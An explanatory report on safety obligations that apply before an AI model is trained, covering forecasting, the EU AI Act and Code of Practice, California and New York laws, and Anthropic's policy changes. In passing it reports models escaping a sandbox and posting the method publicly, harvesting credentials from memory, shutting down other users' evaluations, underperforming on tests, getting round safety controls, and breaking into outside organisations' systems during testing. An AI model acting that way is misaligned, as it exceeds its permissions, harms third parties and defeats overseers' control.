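# Safety commitments made before an AI model is trained

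## What is known about a model before it is trained?

A safety commitment made before training is an obligation that applies to an AI model before the model exists. Some of these obligations come from law, and others from promises that companies publish. Most concern the largest general-purpose models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and address severe harms such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and a developer losing control of its model.

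At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to assess such risks throughout a model's life, including, where appropriate, before and during training. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, listed what a company could tell its government at that stage: the start and end dates, the amount of computation, the data, the location and security of the computers, and who will test the result. Belfield argued that disclosure would take little effort, because a company planning a run of this size already has the information. But the list also includes the model's expected capability level, which a company can only estimate, whereas it decides the dates and data itself.

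### From trial run to release

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training run is the whole process that sets them. Developers begin with small models because they cost less to train. They vary the design and settings, record the results, and extrapolate with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating a model's error or test scores to its size, data and computation. The extrapolation can extend far beyond the trial runs. In *ArchSpace* (2026), a study of language-model design, the longest trial run for a model of about one billion weights used roughly 10 tokens (word fragments) of text per weight, while the full run used about 130. The study started with the settings given by the formula and then tuned them again.

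Next the developer fixes the data and the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the run will use. It now knows its inputs well, and it knows how its earlier models scored. Belfield pointed out that outsiders could cross-check these figures, since compute, duration, dataset size and expected capability should be in some proportion to one another. The contents of the data also help predict what the model will be able to do. For example, a dataset full of biological sequences makes biological skill more likely.

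A description of the training data does not always reveal what a model will be able to do, though. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks; the skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Fixing a bug and exploiting one are related skills, which partly explains the result, but an official reading a description of the training data would have found no mention of cyberattacks.

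Pretraining comes next and usually takes longest. The model learns to predict huge amounts of data, mostly text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The developer watches the prediction error fall and saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, which can be tested. A run with lower error partway through training can still finish with higher error than another run. *ArchSpace* compared runs with different learning rates, the setting that controls how far each update moves the weights. Runs with lower rates had lower error for much of training, but a run with a higher rate finished with the lowest error.

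In post-training, the developer turns this text predictor into an assistant or an agent. It trains the model on worked examples and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, alternating between training and testing until it is satisfied with the results. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from this stage and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. Forecasts based on pretraining alone are therefore less reliable. Later training can change a score substantially. In *ArchSpace*, an extra stage of training on long documents raised the score on one long-document test from 17.5 to 57.0.

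Developers start testing a model and using it inside the company, which is called internal deployment, before post-training is finished. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual gap between internal deployment and release at weeks or months. For OpenAI's GPT-4, it was about six months.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes in unusual detail what a developer learns at this point. Early signs during training suggested a very capable model, so the company withheld the first usable version from most staff for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments. The team found no evidence of coherent hostile goals and recommended going ahead, and Anthropic opened the model to internal use on 24 February 2026. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after that, during ordinary work. Anthropic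 acknowledged that it had not known how much risk the early versions posed when it first deployed them. It was still learning how the model behaved when the weights were finished or nearly finished.

After release, users make requests that no tester anticipated. The developer also can no longer quietly change its mind, especially if it has published the weights for anyone to download. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore calls for developers to estimate, before development, how much more dangerous a model becomes once someone removes its safeguards. This increase in danger is greater for larger models, so it is relevant to choosing a model's size.

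### Loss, score, capability and propensity

"We can predict what the model will be like" may refer to any of four quantities, and predicting one successfully is weak evidence that the next can be predicted.

Loss is a model's average prediction error. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln *p*. A loss of 2.00 corresponds to a typical probability (the geometric mean) of 13.5 per cent. Reducing the loss by one per cent, to 1.98, raises this probability to 13.8 per cent. Loss is smooth and easy to measure, but it has no direct use outside a laboratory.

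A test score measures performance on a fixed set of tasks, such as the share of exam questions that a model answers correctly. Scores usually improve as loss falls, but a model with lower loss can still score worse. All the full pretraining runs in *ArchSpace* ended within one per cent of the lowest loss, but the recipe with the lowest loss did not have the highest score on the study's main set of tests. With losses that close, chance may explain some of the difference in ranking. A developer with an excellent forecast of the final loss, accurate to within one per cent, may still not know which of two models will do better on the tests.

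A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would cause serious harm if misused. When AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, told Mythos Preview to attack vulnerable computer networks and gave it the necessary access, the model carried out multi-stage attacks. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level exercises. Such findings depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance, so a failed attempt shows only that the model did not succeed with that level of effort. Bengio and colleagues add that models in some experiments have underperformed when tested.

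Propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. In testing, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to try to break out of a secured computer and message the researcher in charge. Its success showed capability. It then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being told to, which showed propensity. Propensities often show up as rare events, which makes them hard to measure in advance. For a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported workarounds of safety controls in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored. A test with a thousand trials would probably miss a behaviour that rare.

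Capability and propensity can also move in opposite directions. Anthropic found Mythos Preview less risky than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on every assessment that isolated propensity. It attributed the added danger to the model's greater capability and the new uses people found for it. A forecast that the next model will behave better could therefore be right even if that model does more damage.

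### Why some duties cannot wait for the finished model

METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing a product before release, as car makers do, suits powerful AI badly. An untested car in a factory threatens hardly anyone outside. METR's first concern about AI is theft, since a dangerous checkpoint is worth stealing even halfway through training. A developer can end the risk from public or internal use by stopping that use, but stopping a training run does not make the existing weights any harder to steal, and a thief can run them without the owner's safeguards.

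Staff and AI agents also use models before release. Delaney and colleagues describe "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual refusals so that testers can see the model's full abilities. They also note that internal models often have access to source code, security controls and the systems that train their successors. Early versions of Mythos Preview searched the memory of running programs for passwords and other credentials. One of them, asked to end a single evaluation, shut down all users' similar evaluations. Models can also harm outsiders before release, and a rule that applies only at release would not prevent this. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their safety.

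A company cannot harden its data centres, vet its staff and write monitoring software in the week after a worrying test result. Even with more time, it may not be able to stop a determined state from stealing its model; a speaker in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* noted that experts dispute whether such theft is preventable. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment (roughly, how reliably the model behaves as its developer intends). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling that delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

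Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and found that costs had grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. People find it hard to abandon what they have paid for, and even a company that ignored its past spending would have a stronger incentive to continue as the run progressed, regardless of test results. Suppose a run costs $500 million and the finished model will be worth $700 million. Cancelling before the start forgoes a gain of $200 million. Once $400 million has been spent, another $100 million buys a model worth $700 million, so cancelling forgoes $600 million.

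These are reasons to decide early, but that is also when the developer knows least about the model. An early commitment may require expensive protection against an ability that never appears, or miss one that does. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting on thin evidence can lock in measures that do not work. METR considers tests of finished models necessary, and proposed adding earlier tests, better forecasts and stronger security ahead of them.

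### Plans, forecasts and conditional commitments

Obligations that apply before training take three main forms. A written plan sets out how the developer will run the project safely, including which tests it will use and when, how it will protect the weights, and who can halt the work. Companies usually publish the general part as a safety framework, a standing policy on severe risks. A forecast is a prediction about the model itself, ideally with a probability. A conditional commitment, or if-then commitment, is a promise to take a stated action if a stated condition is met. The condition is often a capability threshold, a specified level of ability at which stronger safeguards are required.

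The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), an early catalogue of safety practices, recommended assessing risks before development, agreeing on safeguards for each risk threshold in advance, and preparing to pause if those safeguards were not ready. It also suggested wording thresholds so that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one.

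A hypothetical company trained its last model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and plans to use ten times as much for its next one. In a simulated break-in of 20 steps, the old model typically completed 6.

- **Plan:** The company will test a checkpoint after each quarter of pretraining and every week during post-training, making 50 attempts at the break-in each time. Its head of security can halt the run without asking the chief executive.
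- **Forecast:** The final loss will fall between 1.80 and 1.83. There is a 20 per cent chance that the finished model will complete all 20 steps.
- **Conditional commitment:** If any checkpoint completes 12 steps in any attempt, nobody will use the model outside the test environment until outside experts confirm that the security of the weights meets a named standard. If they have not confirmed it within 30 days, training stops.

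The trigger is 12 steps, although the company believes the danger begins at 20. This safety buffer allows for growth between tests and for attempts that more skilled testers would have taken further.

Three-quarters of the way through pretraining, a checkpoint completes 14 steps. The loss is exactly what the company expected, and the break-in result is also consistent with its forecast, which gave a one-in-five chance of a model that could finish the exercise. The condition is now met, so the 30 days begin. If the company had published only the plan, it would have the same test result but no duty to act on it. A promise with no schedule of tests would have let the company keep its word by never attempting the break-in.

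## What does the law require before and during training?

The European Union's AI Act can require a company to tell a regulator about a model before pretraining starts. California and New York have laws on the most advanced models, but neither requires notice of a planned training run. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have imposed safety duties before training.

### Notifying the European Commission

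The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", broadly capable models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act uses training compute as a proxy for these abilities and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The "provider" is the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever that company is based.

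The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the notification rule as it stood on 27 July 2026. A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The Act does not define when something "becomes known". "Will" is stronger than "may", so a company that sees an even chance of meeting the condition could argue that it does not know yet. But the wording is impersonal, so a company could hardly defend a late notification on the grounds that only its engineers knew.

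Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate their training compute before pretraining starts and notify the Commission on the basis of that estimate, according to a law firm's summary, Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*. The Commission reasons that training a large model involves "the upfront allocation of compute resources", as quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A company that has reserved the chips for a run knows roughly how much compute it will use. One contribution to the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the Commission, proposed tying notification to the moment a developer commits resources to pretraining.

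A provider can estimate training compute in two ways. The first is to count operations from the model's design, usually with the approximation C ≈ 6PD, where C is compute, P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 250 billion weights and 20 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (2.5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the EU's threshold. The second is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the running time. The same run takes 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days, on 10,000 chips that each peak at 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieve 40 per cent of that. A regulator can compare the two figures, and the *Collection* discusses agreement between methods as one way to verify what a company declares.

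The notification has to contain the information that shows the model meets the condition. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, this includes the compute estimate and the method behind it. A provider can argue in the same notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but if it does so before training, it has to rely on a forecast. The extra duties end when the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the argument. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, which matters because better algorithms let developers do more with less compute.

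The Commission interprets the duties to assess and reduce risk as beginning with the "large pre-training run". Its guidelines, quoted in Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), define this as the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities, and they allow for smaller experimental runs beforehand. A developer can therefore carry out these trial runs before the duties begin. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* adds that the duties continue through every later phase, including changes after release.

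The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists powers to request information, obtain access to a model, require safeguards, and have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It says it prefers to begin with technical talks. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

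### The Code of Practice

The Act requires providers of these models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights, but does not specify how. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns these duties into specific steps. The Code is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, and signing does not conclusively prove compliance.

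Measure 1.1 requires a written safety framework that describes how the company will assess and reduce risks, who is responsible, and which safeguards it will need as its models become more capable. The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. Under Measure 1.4, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets unredacted access to the framework within five business days of that confirmation.

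The framework must also contain forecasts. A signatory divides each major risk into tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. For example, a company whose models have reached the second tier for cyberattacks might estimate a 30 per cent chance of reaching the third by the end of 2027. Because the forecast is about dates, a company can meet the requirement without predicting what its next training run will produce.

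The Code lets companies base these estimates on surveys and forecasts they produce together. That could help, because each company has only a few large models of its own to learn from. The Signatory Taskforce, where signatories and the AI Office meet to talk about the Code, discussed pooled forecasts in 2026 but does not seem to have produced one. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports no agreement on pooled forecasts at the 17 July meeting, where the safety discussion was about monitoring after release and what companies may do when a competitor releases something unsafe.

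During training, Measure 1.2 requires "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points. A company can set these points by date, training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access. The Code doesn't set a fixed interval, but the company has to justify its choice. The hypothetical company that planned to test a checkpoint after each quarter of pretraining would have four trigger points before post-training. A worrying result should lead to a broader assessment. Otherwise, the Code requires a full assessment only before the model goes on the market, and certain reassessments later.

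Measure 4.1 governs how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The risk tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. The company must also apply a safety margin that allows for capability gains after the test, weak elicitation, people getting round the safeguards, and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. A developer whose earlier estimates were too low should therefore use a larger margin, though the Code gives no figure.

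Measure 4.2 contains the Code's nearest equivalent to a duty to stop. Signatories "will only proceed with the development", release or use of a model if they have found its risks acceptable. They must also act if they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. The specific steps are to withhold, restrict or recall the model, add safeguards, and reassess the risks. They do not include pausing a training run, although the measure's opening sentence implies it. Each company decides whether its own model's risks are acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself.

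Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company accept more risk if competitors have already deployed unsafe systems. CADE reports that the AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The clauses weaken the duty in Measure 4.2 because they make one company's acceptable risk depend on another's conduct.

Security duties apply throughout the model's life. A signatory must decide which attackers it intends to keep out, taking into account its models' current and expected capabilities. It can strengthen its protection in stages as a model improves, which is a weakness if capability rises faster than the company can improve its security. These duties do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

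Before release, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report on its tests, its safeguards and how it decided to proceed. The report must also describe how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and how later versions may differ in capabilities and propensities. The Code thus requires a forecast about particular models, but the first of them has finished training by the time the company sends the report.

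### Seven dates in a training run

Suppose the company planning the 87-day run above has signed the Code and has never crossed the EU's line before.

- **1 March 2027:** The company puts the run at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and now knows that the model will cross the line.
- **8 March:** Pretraining starts.
- **15 March:** The two weeks for notifying the Commission run out, and the company notifies that day.
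- **6 April:** The run passes 10²⁵ FLOP.
- **12 April:** The four weeks for confirming the framework run out.
- **19 April:** The five business days for giving the AI Office access run out.
- **3 June:** Pretraining ends.

Because of the words "becomes known", the company must notify five weeks before 20 April, which would be the deadline if the duty depended only on crossing the line. But the AI Office may not see the framework until day 42, when the run is almost half finished, and neither the Act nor the Code requires the company to wait for a reply at any point.

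The four weeks run from the actual notification, so a company that notified on 1 March would have to confirm its framework by 29 March. Notifying promptly therefore leaves less time to write the framework. The other deadline, two weeks before the model goes on the market, would come first only if the company planned to release the model before 12 April. Established signatories already have a framework and need only keep it up to date, so the late start mainly affects new signatories.

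### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Because this total includes compute the developer intends to use, a company comes under the law as soon as it starts a large enough training run. Most of the duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

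Such a company must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, protects unreleased weights, and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Unlike the EU's Code, SB 53 requires no forecast and no tests at intervals during training. The company doesn't have to review its risk assessments until it is deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. A framework that requires no tests until training is finished could therefore comply with SB 53.

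SB 53 gives companies' promises legal force. If a developer's framework commits it to halt training when a checkpoint reaches a certain threshold, and the developer continues anyway, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could weaken a promise before the threshold is reached.

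New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. New York allows 72 hours for reporting a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

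| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Notify the Commission once it becomes known that the model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | No duty to report the run | No duty to report the run |
| When training starts | Duties to assess risk and secure the weights begin, on the Commission's reading | Framework duty covers large developers starting a run meant to pass 10²⁶ FLOP | Much the same as California |
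| Internal use | Some internal use counts as placing the model on the market | Framework must address it; the state receives summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Framework must address it |
| Release | Full risk assessment and Model Report beforehand | Public transparency report | Public transparency report |
| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

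For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $1.5 billion. A fine of $1 million would make little difference to a company spending hundreds of millions on a single training run. In the American states, publicity and the risk of lawsuits probably put more pressure on developers than the fines.

### Two American attempts at earlier duties

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, covered models that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Before starting the initial training, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, write a detailed safety protocol, and build a way to shut everything down promptly, including the training run. The protocol would have had to state when the developer would use that shutdown, so the bill would have required a conditional commitment before training. If a violation caused death, serious damage or an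 imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute, and 30 per cent for later violations.

An early draft would also have let a developer escape most of the duties by determining, before training, that its model would not have hazardous capabilities. Lawmakers dropped this option before the final vote. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, while smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later, SB 53 still used size as a proxy for danger but imposed much lighter duties.

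The federal government tried to learn about training runs in advance. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, models above 10²⁶ FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP. The reports were to cover planned training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. Wilful violations of the Act carry a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports from companies that were training such a model or planned to do so within six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalised the regulation.

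The order required companies to report their plans, but not to postpone a training run or wait for approval. The information officials would have received is close to Belfield's list of what a company could tell its government before training.

### Does the EU Act reach training and internal testing?

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into outside organisations' systems during testing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained access to three organisations' systems. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. These cases raised the question of whether the AI Act covers what a developer does with a model before release.

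Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development activity on AI models before they go on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) makes a similar exception for research, development and prototyping (quoted in a Commission consultation paper hosted by Open Future, 2025). Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He added that lawmakers had never envisaged agents escaping during tests, and that it would be a stretch to treat an escaped agent as one its developer had put into service (reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

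In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel describes the EU AI Act as product legislation built around placing things on the market. Even the Act's definition of "provider" depends on market placement. Several of the Commission's strongest powers, such as withdrawal and recall, can do little about a model that nobody outside the company can obtain.

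However, the Commission told Soares that the duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 52 is the best textual evidence for that view. It creates a duty to notify once it is known that a model "will" cross a compute threshold, which is mostly useful before training ends, and training usually ends before release. If the Act did not cover models in development, the clause would apply mainly to models that a company kept training after release. The research exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory, a definition that hardly fits a break-out. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns more generally that the Act can apply to research despite its exceptions.

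Under the Commission's guidelines, a company can also place a model on the market without offering it to anyone, by using it in internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial service might therefore count as placed on the market, while a checkpoint in a sealed test environment would not. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

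The two positions are easiest to reconcile for a model that its developer intends to sell in the EU. The developer has to prepare its framework and assess risk during training, because it will have to account for that work at release. A model that stays inside the company is harder to bring within the Act's scope. This reading also leaves the Commission little room to intervene during a training run.

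A Commission official told Euronews anonymously, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," a narrower position than the one the Commission gave Soares. The official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes these cases as the first test of the rules. The Commission compares them to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Under that approach, a careless test could bring a penalty if it reached a European customer, but not if it stayed contained.

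According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required after models escaped during testing in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers but needs political backing, money and expertise to use them. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed to a practical limit: a provider can say that it has fixed the problem, or has shut the model down and moved on to another.

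The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission, in its first requests to leading providers, asked among other things whether models run in environments they cannot escape. On 9 October the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

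The Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026, or in January if they are delayed, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. The Commission has made no finding against either company, and a spokesperson said that it was still assessing their replies.

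## What have AI companies promised to do before training, and what became of it?

European and Californian law both rely on safety frameworks that companies write for themselves, so much of the laws' effect depends on what the companies choose to promise. The most demanding promise was not to train a model if the company could not make it safe. Anthropic made a version of that promise in 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026. Nine months later it delayed a training run anyway, and described the delay as voluntary.

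### The Seoul commitments

The governments of Britain and South Korea announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024. The sixteen original signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Mistral AI in France and Zhipu.ai in China. More companies joined over the following months.

Companies promised to assess risks before deployment, but to do so before and during training only "as appropriate". A company that thought an assessment before training was unnecessary could therefore skip it without breaking the promise.

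The signatories also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, in the most extreme case a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if its safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold. The promise covers training because it includes development. Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report prepared for the summit, specifically praised the commitment to halt dangerous models.

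The companies agreed to consult governments and others about the thresholds, but each wrote its own. Suppose one company sets its threshold at any serious help to a novice trying to make a known pathogen, and another sets it at serious help beyond what rival models already give. The first might have to abandon a model that the second could keep training. Each company also judges for itself whether its safeguards are good enough.

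The promise has a second weakness, which better thresholds would not fix. A company can sincerely promise never to develop a model it cannot control and still start training one, because it does not yet know what the model will be able to do. The commitment is therefore more likely to interrupt a training run than to prevent it from starting.

Signatories to the commitments reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, to show how they had met the commitments. In March 2025, METR counted published policies from ten of the original sixteen signatories. The commitments set no penalty for signatories that did not publish one.

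### Anthropic's original promise

Anthropic published its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions in its changelog, and the promises about training changed a great deal between the first and the last.

Version 1 used "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, which Anthropic modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level described what a model could do and the safeguards it would need. If Anthropic could build a more dangerous model before it could provide those safeguards, it would pause training. It would also test models during training, at set intervals of time and effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms.

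The company also promised to define the tests for each level before it built models at the level below. Without those tests, a developer training an ASL-3 model could not tell when it had become an ASL-4 model. The developer would have to set the threshold later, when it already had an expensive model and a strong interest in finding that the model fell below the threshold.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required its staff to make the case that a model was well below each capability threshold. It argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

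With the new version, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed the old one. It had finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic elicitation techniques out of others. In one field, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety buffer it had promised. Anthropic judged that these lapses had added minimal risk, and it deserves some credit for reporting them. It concluded that it needed to track its compliance better and that its policy needed more flexibility. To make the policy more flexible, it lengthened the interval between tests and dropped the fixed buffer.

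Version 2.1, in March 2025, removed the promise to define the next level's tests in advance. Anthropic explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This is reasonable, since a model may be an expert in virology and still be poor at working unsupervised, so there may be no single "next level" to define. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

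This changed the deadline for the work. The old promise required Anthropic to define the next danger before building a model that might approach it, while the new one required it to look again only after a model had forced an upgrade. Anthropic could have solved the problem of levels by promising to define the next threshold separately in each field. Version 2.1 added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and split the one for AI research into two, but it no longer required the company to define thresholds in advance. The policy's changelog records the removal of the old promise, but on its public updates page Anthropic described the changes as minor and mentioned only the new promise.

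The next amendment came on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3 safeguards. The amendment narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting the weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by tricking the public version than through theft by an employee. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic changed the standard just before having to meet it, which gives outsiders reason to wonder whether the deadline prompted the argument.

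### What version 3 changed

By early 2026 Anthropic was finding its thresholds hard to apply. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research. But it admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

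Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations resemble the safeguards the old policy required, but they call for a strong argument that a model is safe instead of lists of controls. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

What Anthropic recommends for all companies differs most from what it plans to do itself when AI could dramatically speed up AI research. It recommends that any company with such a model be able to show that even attackers backed by the most powerful states could not do much more harm by stealing the weights. It thinks this would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels on a scale from RAND, a research organisation. Its own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects, keep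 and analyse records of all critical AI development, assess its models' alignment, and publish the results. Research on preventing theft by states is valuable, but it does not protect models while the research is under way. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had launched the security projects, which was its first goal for them, and it set more detailed goals for the work itself.

Version 3 introduced two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these "public goals" rather than "hard commitments", and grades its own progress. It says it will try not to lower a goal just because it has missed it. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from the company's models and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy approve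 each report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report.

These reports cover models that already exist. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, but it doesn't have to publish anything before pretraining. The remaining promises to delay development apply only to extremely capable models, and depend on what competitors have built or how safe they are.

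Anthropic issued four more versions between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company may pause whenever it thinks fit, without requiring it to do so. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, which a model now reaches if it can substitute for one of the world's few leading specialists. Version 3.4 restricted the fully unredacted Risk Reports to a group of at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with ordinary clearance could read them.

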